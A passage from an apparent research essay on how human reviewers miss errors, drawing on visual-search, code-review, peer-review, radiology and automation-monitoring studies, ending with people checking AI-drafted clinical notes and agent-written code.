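Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis set low prevalence at 2–5%, and few went below 1%. To study much rarer targets, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) used records of millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and that players found these only 27% of the time. They found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs describe the relationship between frequency and detection as logarithmic, meaning that detection fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold drop in frequency.

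General boredom or a habit of answering "no" cannot explain this. Half of the searches contained a forbidden item, as Mitroff pointed out in a Medical Xpress report (2013), so players were regularly finding other items. People may miss rare targets because they direct their attention towards the features of targets they see often. Consistent with this, Becker and colleagues found that inserting known targets into a search improved detection mainly for rare targets of the same kind. Players have also had little chance to learn what a rare item looks like, and it is hard to tell from the game records whether they miss it because it is unfamiliar or because it is rare.

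A document's overall error density may therefore be the wrong measure of how likely a reviewer is to miss a particular error. Suppose a draft has thirty clumsy sentences and one invented reference. The reviewer finds something on every page, but gets practice only at spotting clumsy sentences. If the game data carry over to reading, the reviewer is at risk of missing the invented reference because errors of its kind are rare, however many other errors the draft contains.

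### From images to documents

In these experiments, participants give one answer, yes or no, for each image. Someone reviewing a document searches a long text without knowing how many errors it contains, and can report any number of them. Some medical images are more like documents. A slide from a cervical cancer test can hold thousands of cells, and a specialist may correctly mark one abnormal cell, overlook a second and mark a healthy one, producing a hit, a miss and a false alarm on the same slide. Researchers handle such cases with *free-response* methods, which use the number of false alarms instead of a false-alarm rate. These methods suit documents well, because calculating a rate requires counting everything the reviewer could have wrongly reported, and there is no obvious way to count that on a page of prose.

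Quitting early also has different effects in image search and document review. Someone who quits an image too soon can miss only what is in that image, and then starts again on the next one. A reviewer can quit on a single claim, by not opening its source, or on the whole document, by skimming the last twenty pages. Reviewers who quit on the document mainly miss late errors, which has no equivalent in a series of separate images. Finding one error may also affect the search for the next, but a test with at most one target per image can't measure that effect.

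The criterion shift is more likely to carry over to document review than the hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per image on average, whereas a reviewer can usually turn back a page. But a reviewer still has to decide whether a figure looks odd enough to query, and low prevalence can affect that decision as it affects the decision about whether a grey shape is a gun. The size of the shift is much harder to predict. Two errors in 400 figures is a prevalence of 0.5%, below the range that most of the laboratory experiments covered, and reviewers seldom get the immediate feedback that makes the shift larger.

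Reviewers mostly learn about the errors they find, not the ones they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that in that situation, the time people took to find targets affected how long they kept looking when there was no target. A reviewer who has spotted several typos within seconds might similarly conclude that a few seconds per paragraph is enough, which is far too little time to check a calculation.

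Expectations can also come from other people. A manager who tells a reviewer that two colleagues have already checked a report implies that errors will be rare. Caruso and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which small differences in the opening instructions had a large effect on how people searched when they received no feedback.

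## Reviewing code: file position and size of the change

Reviewers who run out of time or attention should miss more of the errors near the end of a document. Code review is a good place to look for this pattern, because programmers do it constantly and their tools record it. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits to one or more files that colleagues check before it joins the main code. Popular tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list the files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top, so a reviewer may read Controller.java before Model.java just because of the file names.

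### Comments on early and late files

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, only 26,685 of which had comments from reviewers. Excluding comments by bots and replies to earlier comments, they found that files lower in the list received fewer comments. The correlation was modest (ρ = −0.20), and weaker (−0.15) for comments on the code as first submitted.

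Their statistical model also accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. The estimated odds of receiving any comment are roughly 30% lower for a file at the bottom of the list than for one at the top. Test files have about half the odds of other files, so whether a file contains tests matters more than its place in the list.

Comments are a crude measure of how well reviewers find defects. Many are questions or remarks about style, and an existing comment can influence what the next reviewer looks for. Reviewers also sometimes point out a problem once and ask the author to fix it everywhere, which makes early files look more closely read than they were. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests by hand and found these fix-everywhere comments in eight.

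### Two planted defects

The same researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a planted defect. In the "Corner Case" defect, the documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave level 2 no discount. In the "Missing Break" defect, a missing one-word command made the program apply the UK shipping rate and then double it. About half of the participants saw the Corner Case file first and the Missing Break file last, and the rest saw them the other way round. None of the participants knew that the code contained planted defects.

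The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Defect | Found when in first file | Found when in last file | Odds ratio, first to last | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner Case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 | 1.2 to 6.0 |
| Missing Break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 | 0.7 to 3.1 |

When the Corner Case defect was in the first file, 34 people found it and 22 did not. When it was in the last file, 18 found it and 32 did not. The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who did not) were 64% lower in the last file (p = 0.011). *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) restates this as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, but the 64% is a difference in odds. The probability of finding the defect was 69% higher when it came first (61% against 36%), and the result applies only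 to the Corner Case defect.

The data are inconclusive on whether position affected detection of the Missing Break defect (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters less for this defect because a reviewer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern, whereas finding the Corner Case defect requires comparing the code with its documentation. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish that position affected the two defects differently. If position affected both equally, a gap this large between their odds ratios would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

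Everyone had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so a comparison within each person makes better use of the data. Of the 106 participants, 34 found only the defect in the first file, 16 found only the one in the last, 26 found both, and 30 found neither. If position made no difference, a split as uneven as 34 to 16 would be unlikely (p ≈ 0.015). This is fairly good evidence that position matters on average, even in a change of about 250 lines.

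Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. They may have missed more defects in the last file because they spent less time on it, although some of the extra time on the first may have gone on working out what the program did. Without a count of false alarms, it is also unclear whether people read the last file less closely or became less willing to report what they saw. About three quarters of participants said that position had not influenced whether they found each defect.

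### Later bug fixes in 182 projects

If reviewers miss more defects in late files, programmers should repair those files more often afterwards. Rahman and colleagues looked for this in 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, from 182 projects in five programming languages. They followed 756,814 cases in which a later pull request changed one of the files again. If the next pull request to change a file included a bug fix to it, they labelled the file as having a "latent bug", which the earlier review had presumably missed. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in programmers' descriptions of their edits.

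The share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% at position 1 to 61.5% at position 30. The trend is statistically significant because there are so many files, but position accounts for only about 0.05% of the variation in which files later needed a fix (r = 0.022). The effect was much larger in Fregnan's experiment, where participants missed 60% of the defects in last files and 43% of those in first files. That is a ratio of 1.4, compared with 1.08 for latent bugs between positions 1 and 30. One likely reason is that most later bug fixes have little to do with what a reviewer overlooked in the previous change.

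Even the small trend may not come from reviewers' attention. Alphabetical order sorts files by folder and name, so early and late files tend to differ in kind, with test files often coming late. Rahman and colleagues point out that shared core code may come early and is often more prone to defects, which would hide an effect of position rather than create one. They did not control for how complex each file was or how often programmers changed it.

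Position is also mixed up with size, because only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the two percentages describe different sets of changes. The tracing method adds noise because a fix may repair a fault that is older than the reviewed change. The data also exclude files that nobody changed again. In an earlier survey by the same team, only 42% of reviewers said they followed the alphabetical order.

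The size of the change had a larger relationship with latent bugs, but not a steady one. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones spread their attention too thin. But review alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 25 percentage points and the rise that follows, because programmers probably make different kinds of change in two files than in ten. Rahman and colleagues also advise against treating ten files as a target.

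In their data, each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. This compounds, so a file in a twelve-file change has about 60% lower odds of a comment than a file in a two-file change. Reviewers evidently do not increase their comments in proportion to the material. Files with a latent bug had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Reviewers may comment most on the files that look risky, so this doesn't mean that comments are useless.

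### Missed security defects in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. The best predictor of whether reviewers caught the defect was the number of directories the change touched. For each extra directory, the odds that they caught it were about 24% lower.

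The number of files and the number of changed lines were so closely correlated with the number of directories that the model could include only one of the three. The result could therefore reflect how scattered the change was or how much there was to read. A scattered change may also contain subtler defects.

Reviewers did better with defects they could recognise from a few lines of code. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 9 of 81 failures to check user input and 3 of 65 uses of a resource the program had already released. These shares are not recall rates, because Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed defects differently. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for keywords, including the names of several dangerous functions, and traced the missed ones from the project's bug tracker. The search may have made dangerous functions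 look easier to catch than they are.

Reviewers had 4.55 times the odds of catching a security defect when the change was a bug fix. Paul and colleagues think people are more careful when reviewing bug fixes. This would match the image-search finding that people miss fewer targets when they expect to find them. Bug fixes may also differ from other changes in ways that make defects easier to see.

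### Recall when inspectors read every line

Reviewers of pull requests can skim or skip files. In a formal *inspection*, which Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, a team reads all of the code line by line, usually at 100 to 200 lines an hour. Experiments on inspection give a baseline for how much people miss when they are supposed to read every line.

Reviewers miss many errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, estimates that a single code inspector finds 20–40% of errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60%. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports an average of 34% for software inspections and reviews, which is within Panko's range for code, but individual results range from 8.5% to 92.7%. These results vary too widely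 for any single figure to represent a careful reader's recall.

Most of these experiments used planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students, who knew only that their spreadsheet might contain errors, found 54 of the 97, or 56%, which is close to the average for planted errors. They found 69% of slips in carrying out a correct plan, such as entering the wrong number, but only 48% of errors in the plan itself.

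Aurigemma and Panko also describe an experiment by Anderson in which 65 experienced spreadsheet users looked for 15 planted errors. On average, they found 37% of the errors. Only 2% of the users noticed a faulty date, while 58% noticed that a formula omitted a variable. Omissions are therefore not always hard to detect, although all the AI reviewers in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions. A reader who sees the variable elsewhere in the spreadsheet has a clue that the formula is missing something.

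Adding inspectors helps less than it would if every error were equally easy to catch. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, reports that individuals found 63% of the errors in one spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. With equally catchable errors, three people who each find 63% would together find 95%. In a code experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% and teams of three found 44%, compared with 54% by the same calculation. Poor teamwork could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not much. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of people who had worked alone into every possible group of three and got 81%. More likely, people tend to miss the same errors, so a second or third reader mostly finds what the first one found.

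### Reading rate and size

Software companies have long told inspectors to read slowly. The best support for this advice comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009). Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had logged their own reviews. Faster reviews tended to remove a smaller share of defects, even after adjusting for differences in the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

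*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a starker contrast. Programmers on a set of avionics projects found 14% of the defects when they checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour, while colleagues who inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The colleagues were also reviewing someone else's work, so speed was not the only difference between the two groups.

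Older studies usually report *yield*, the number of defects found per line, rather than recall, the share of defects found. Yield equals the number of defects per line multiplied by recall, so a yield of 10 per 1,000 lines could mean that inspectors found half of 20 defects or a fifth of 50. Panko summarises two such studies, by Basili and Perricone and by Russell. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

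| Study | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Panko treats the falling yields as evidence that reviewers miss more errors when they rush. But Russell's inspectors found about six errors an hour at every speed, which has two possible explanations. Finding an error may take roughly ten minutes of reading, so that people who rush through more code miss most of the extra errors. Or discussing and recording each error may take time, so that inspectors move more slowly through code with a higher density of errors. Kemerer and Paulk's results favour the first explanation, because they measured the share of defects removed, but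 both could be true.

Advice about size has the same weakness. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. But larger changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance if a programmer has renamed something in hundreds of places. Panko notes that experimenters have not varied size systematically. The closest evidence he cites is Barnard and Price's report that inspectors found 72% more errors when the pieces of code were smaller.

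Reviewers' expertise may matter more than the review process. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Porter and colleagues found that expertise best predicted how many defects an inspection detected, and that changing the procedure made little difference.

### Defects per line

None of these studies varied the number of defects in one piece of code, as Ahr did with typing errors. That comparison would be useful because the density of defects varies in real code. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors found between 8 and 61 defects per 1,000 lines across twelve parts of one program. Nobody knows how many they missed, so we can't tell whether recall was higher in the parts with more defects per line. Aurigemma and Panko did know the number of errors in each spreadsheet,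 but they analysed recall by type of error rather than by number.

Inspected code also mostly has a higher density of errors than a nearly clean document. In four large collections of industrial data that Panko lists, average error rates ranged from 19 to 37 per 1,000 lines. The imaginary financial report from the start had 5 per 1,000 figures. Fregnan's experiment came closer to that, with two defects in about 250 lines, or 8 per 1,000. Participants caught 48% of them, which is more than Panko's 20–40% for single code inspectors, but the defects were too different to infer anything about density from the comparison.

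Spreadsheet formulas offer an indirect clue. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports an experiment by Panko in which people were much worse at detecting errors in long formulas than in short ones. A single error in a long formula means a lower error density, but long formulas are also harder to understand, which alone could explain the result.

Two studies suggest how one defect affects the search for another. In Fregnan's experiment, 26 people found both defects, close to the 24.5 expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. In the Chromium OS data, each additional comment on a file was associated with slightly lower odds that reviewers caught its security defect (an odds ratio of 0.98). Writing up lesser problems may have distracted reviewers from the serious one, or the files that attracted many comments may have been harder to review.

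## Manuscripts and scans that contain several errors at once

When a document contains many errors, finding some of them may make a reviewer less likely to find the rest. In relevant trials, medical journals planted errors in a paper, sent it to their usual reviewers and counted how many of the errors the reviewers mentioned.

### Planted errors in journal papers

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report mentioned an average of two errors. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a survey of how journals assess papers, none spotted more than five. Godlee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they don't know the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. Neither condition changed the number of errors they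 reported.

In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a made-up drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who reviewed it reported about a third of the major errors and just under a quarter of the minor ones.

In the largest trial, which tested training, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) sent about 600 BMJ reviewers three papers, several months apart, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group got no training.

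| Group | Major errors reported, second paper | Major errors reported, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers reported almost one more major error than untrained ones. About six months later, the gap had narrowed to roughly half an error and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Even the self-study group did not report nearly two thirds of the major errors in the second paper. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

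Schroter, Black and colleagues found in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that reviewers across all groups reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The average probably rose partly because weaker reviewers dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper reported an average of 2.11 of its errors, compared with 2.67 for those who reviewed at least one more.

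### Detecting an error and reporting it

A count of three errors out of nine is ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer notices each major error with probability 0.6 but writes up at most three. That reviewer will mention 2.97 errors on average. A reviewer who notices only a third of the errors but writes up all of them will mention 3.0 on average. A journal that counts comments cannot tell these reviewers apart, although the first notices nearly twice as many errors. The same problem arises with an AI reviewer limited to a fixed number of comments.

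Some reviewers do not report every error they notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one from Godlee's trial, without knowing that it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls listing three fatal flaws and telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. Greenhalgh offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did the same. If so, the trial measured how many errors reviewers thought worth writing down rather than how many they noticed.

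Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper. They expect this to have affected all three groups equally. But trained reviewers recommended rejection more often, so stopping early may have lowered their error counts more. If so, the trial understates the benefit of training.

Still, a habit of listing only two or three flaws is unlikely to explain most of the unreported errors. If nearly all reviewers had followed such a rule, they would have reported similar numbers of errors, but the numbers varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. Even without such a rule, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally likely to report each error. Some reviewers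 evidently reported many more errors than others, though individual reviewers may have stopped early at different points.

Comparing reviewers by their verdicts also doesn't show whether they stop once they have found enough errors to reject a paper. In Schroter's trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. In Baxt's trial, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions reported 30%, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17%. Reviewers who reject papers could report more errors even if they stop early, because a reviewer who notices more errors has more reason to reject, and someone who stops after three errors still reports more than someone who noticed only one.

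A reviewer's opinion of a paper can also affect how many errors they report. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals reviewed two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that showed no difference. They may have looked harder for faults in a disappointing paper, or they may have been more willing to report doubts they would otherwise have let pass.

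### Thirty-nine discrepancies in one paper

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. This largely avoided the problem of verdicts, because participants did not have to decide whether to accept the paper. The paper contained 39 discrepancies, all of which had got past the journal's reviewers. For example, it gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%.

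Readers missed 95% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. The most noticeable one was a difference between the treatment and control groups at the start of the study, and 82% of readers missed it. Few readers can have stopped looking because they already had enough evidence to reject the paper, but many may not have tried hard. The typical reader spent 20 minutes on the task, and only 30% said afterwards that they had searched both of the first two tables for discrepancies.

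The results also show that it is unsafe to assume readers will catch a document with many errors. If every reader had the same 4.7% chance of noticing each discrepancy, independently of the others, only about 15% would have found none. Because some discrepancies were harder to spot than others, the expected share would be even lower, so the readers themselves must have differed greatly. One reader found 26 discrepancies. The 99 who found at least one noticed about five on average, or 12% of the total, so most of them did not go on to find the rest after noticing that something was wrong with the paper.

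Neither Cole's study nor the journal trials can show whether finding one error *caused* reviewers to miss others. That would require removing some errors from the same paper and testing whether reviewers then found more of the rest. Researchers have run the equivalent test with medical images.

### Missing a second abnormality

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that finding one abnormality in a scan seemed to make them more likely to miss another. They called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that readers are satisfied by the first find and stop looking. Many psychologists now doubt that theory and use the neutral term *subsequent search misses*. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that these misses account for up to a third of some kinds of scan-reading error.

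In the standard radiology experiment, readers see the same image with and without an added abnormality, and the experimenter compares how often they find the original abnormality. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, used this design with photographs of forests. They hid up to two faint faces in each scene, some easy to see and others hard, and participants had about 30 seconds per scene on average.

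Sixty members of the public found 58% of the hard faces when the scene had no other face and 48% when it also had an easy one. Eighteen radiologists did the same task and found 69% without the easy face and 50% with it. The effects were moderate (*d<sub>z</sub>* was 0.49 for the public and 0.68 for the radiologists, where *d<sub>z</sub>* is the average change divided by its standard deviation across people). The photographs were otherwise identical, so the added face must have caused the drop.

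### Stopping early

The first test of the original theory seemed to refute it. Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but missed more of the original abnormalities. However, total time includes the time spent examining the first find, so it can stay the same even when readers search the rest of the image less thoroughly. This happened in a later study of CT scans, which consist of many images called slices. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed an added abnormality and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan, so the total barely changed.

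Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted the time people spent reporting a face from their search times. Members of the public searched for 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone in the scene, but for only 12.8 seconds when they found an easy face and missed the hard one. People who kept looking for longer after finding an easy face also had a smaller drop in detecting hard faces when an easy one was present (*r* = −0.32). That correlation is modest, but each person saw only 12 scenes of each relevant kind, so the individual scores were very noisy.

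Stopping sooner after a find was a reasonable strategy in this experiment. A hard face appeared in 12 of the 36 scenes with an easy face and in 12 of the 24 without one, so someone who had found an easy face was less likely to be missing anything than someone who had found nothing. The opposite may be true in documents. Codex's errors were clustered in a minority of its investment memos, so a reader who found one error had good reason to search the rest of that memo more closely.

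Early stopping cannot explain every miss. In an eye-tracking study by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler searches for a letter T among Ls, people had looked at about half of the second targets they missed.

### Looking for more of the same

Another explanation is that finding one target makes people look for similar targets and overlook different ones. Biggs and colleagues tested this with nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item in simulated luggage. People missed a second item less often when it resembled the first in colour or category, and least often when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical items, so a bias towards similar targets cannot be the only cause.

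If this carries over to documents, a reviewer who has just corrected several typing errors may miss a false claim even when false claims are not rare.

### Memory and attention

Keeping track of the first find may also use memory or attention that the reader needs for the rest of the search. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the screen after they clicked it. In a related experiment, the search ended as soon as people found one target. When the same display came back later without that target, they found the remaining target as often as in displays that had only ever contained one.

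Part of this interference is the *attentional blink*, in which people often fail to notice a second target for about half a second after noticing the first. The blink is too short to explain much of the drop in recall in Ahr's most crowded typescript, where readers came across an error every few seconds.

Reluctance to report can also contribute to missed abnormalities. In early studies with film X-rays, adding an abnormality mostly lowered the hit rate without changing the false alarm rate. Adamo and colleagues note that both rates tended to fall in later studies with digital X-rays, which suggests that radiologists had become less willing to report anything further. The cause of this change is unclear. Asking radiologists to describe their search aloud reduced the misses, perhaps because it made them more deliberate.

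### Effects that disappear when recalculated

Some apparent subsequent search misses are artefacts of the way researchers calculated them. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, give an example in which people find a hard target 65% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. Researchers usually took the trials in which people found the easy target first and counted how often they went on to find the hard one. If people find the hard target first in a fifth of the trials where they find both, this method gives about 60% instead of 65%, because it leaves out trials in which the hard target happened to be easy to spot.

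When Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of their own data sets. In a third, published by another group, it shrank but remained. For that data set, Adamo and colleagues list effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) from 0.93 to 1.63 depending on the method, with 0.95 for the corrected one. The effect also remains in Hollingworth's results after the correction. After finding an easy face first, members of the public found 46% of the hard faces, compared with the 55% expected if the first find had no effect. Radiologists found 47%, compared with an expected 66%, but there were only 18 of them, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

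The effect therefore seems real, but older studies that report small effects deserve little weight. The image experiments also provide little evidence about documents with ten or forty errors. Most of their displays contained at most two targets, so they cannot show whether each error found makes the next one harder to detect or whether most of the decline in detection follows the first find.

### When another reviewer has already found a bug

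Code reviewers often see colleagues' comments before they start reading. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalıklı and Bacchelli tested whether such comments distract reviewers. They asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed some of them an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. Developers who saw a comment about a kind of bug that reviewers do not normally consider were more likely to find another bug of that kind. A comment about a more familiar kind of bug had no such effect. Neither type of comment measurably reduced detection of other kinds of bug.

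As with simulated luggage, reviewers found more of the similar bugs, but here they did not find fewer of the dissimilar ones. A colleague's comment may disrupt readers less than finding a bug themselves, since they don't have to work out what is wrong or write it up. Yet in Fregnan's code review experiment, finding one defect themselves did not seem to make people miss the other.

Both experiments were too small to rule out a moderate drop in detection. If 85 people are split into two equal groups and about half of each group find a bug, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 21 percentage points. A ten-point drop, like the one Hollingworth and colleagues found with hidden faces, could easily go unnoticed.

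## People checking drafts written by AI

Someone who checks AI drafts every day learns roughly how often the AI is wrong. If it is nearly always right, they may start to check less closely and miss the few errors that remain. Psychologists had the same worry about pilots in the early 1990s, as automation took over more cockpit work. Some of their experiments varied how often the automation failed, which recent experiments with AI drafts have mostly not done.

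### Monitoring automation in the 1990s

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer and manage the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer always caught 14 of them for some people, leaving two for the person to catch, and always caught nine for others, leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

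People with the alternating computer caught more than 80% of the remaining faults after the first 40 minutes. People with the consistent computer did significantly worse from the second ten-minute block onwards. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency, arguing that people who always see the same level of reliability make up their minds about the automation early and then stop questioning it.

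Among people with the consistent computer, it made no significant difference whether two faults or seven were left to catch. This is the comparison closest to error density. Two faults in ten minutes is 12 an hour and seven is 42, and the result is surprising because detection nearly doubled over roughly that range in Deese and Ormond's radar experiment. But there were presumably only about six people at each level, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

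For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring, so people had to detect all 16 faults themselves. Those who had worked with the consistent computer improved but still detected fewer than the others. They may have improved because faults had become more common, or because a total failure is easier to notice than an occasional one.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what appears to be the same experiment, but they also tested people whose only task was to watch the gauges. Those people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks to do. A reviewer who sets aside an hour to check one draft may be less prone to it than someone who approves drafts between other work.

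Molloy and Parasuraman then tested a much rarer event. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. This was true of a simple monitoring task and of a complex one done alongside other tasks, but people who did only the complex task performed equally well early and late. Everyone had a single failure to find, so the experiment tests placement. Its result resembles the lower detection of defects in the last file of a code review.

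These experiments, like Mackworth's clock task, apply only partly to documents, because a fault on the gauges disappeared within ten seconds.

### Medical messages and notes

Doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients and to write up consultations. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. These rates don't show whether reviewers would catch a larger share if errors were more common.

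Reviewers may catch more omissions if they can consult the source. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians who could do so found 50.4% of omissions, though Fox and colleagues regard that figure as optimistic. Omissions matter a great deal because they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes.

Errors in such notes also tend to occur together. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial note-writing products on the same 142 consultations and found a verified failure in 31% of the 565 notes. The 618 verified findings averaged about 3.5 per faulty note, although some may describe the same fault. If the findings had been spread randomly across the notes, about two thirds would have contained at least one. Doctors who use these products therefore see mostly clean notes and some with several errors.

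### Silent defects in code

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar problem, because code can run and pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it contained a "silent" defect that the test did not catch. The researchers warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

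People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They recognised another four but failed to fix them. The share fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, as in Ahr's proofreading experiment.

Most misses happened because people did not check the right thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, people had done nothing that could have exposed it. In only five cases, they produced the evidence but did not see what it meant. In image-search terms, they had mostly failed to look at the target, rather than looked at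 it and dismissed it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory test, such as running the code again or asking the agent to check its own work. These checks may have falsely reassured them, as they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a defect in place. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it, although they must have spent some of the extra time fixing it.

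Dissanayake and colleagues gave everyone defective code in four of six tasks, so the error rate did not vary. But two comparisons within the experiment suggest that people's expectations matter.

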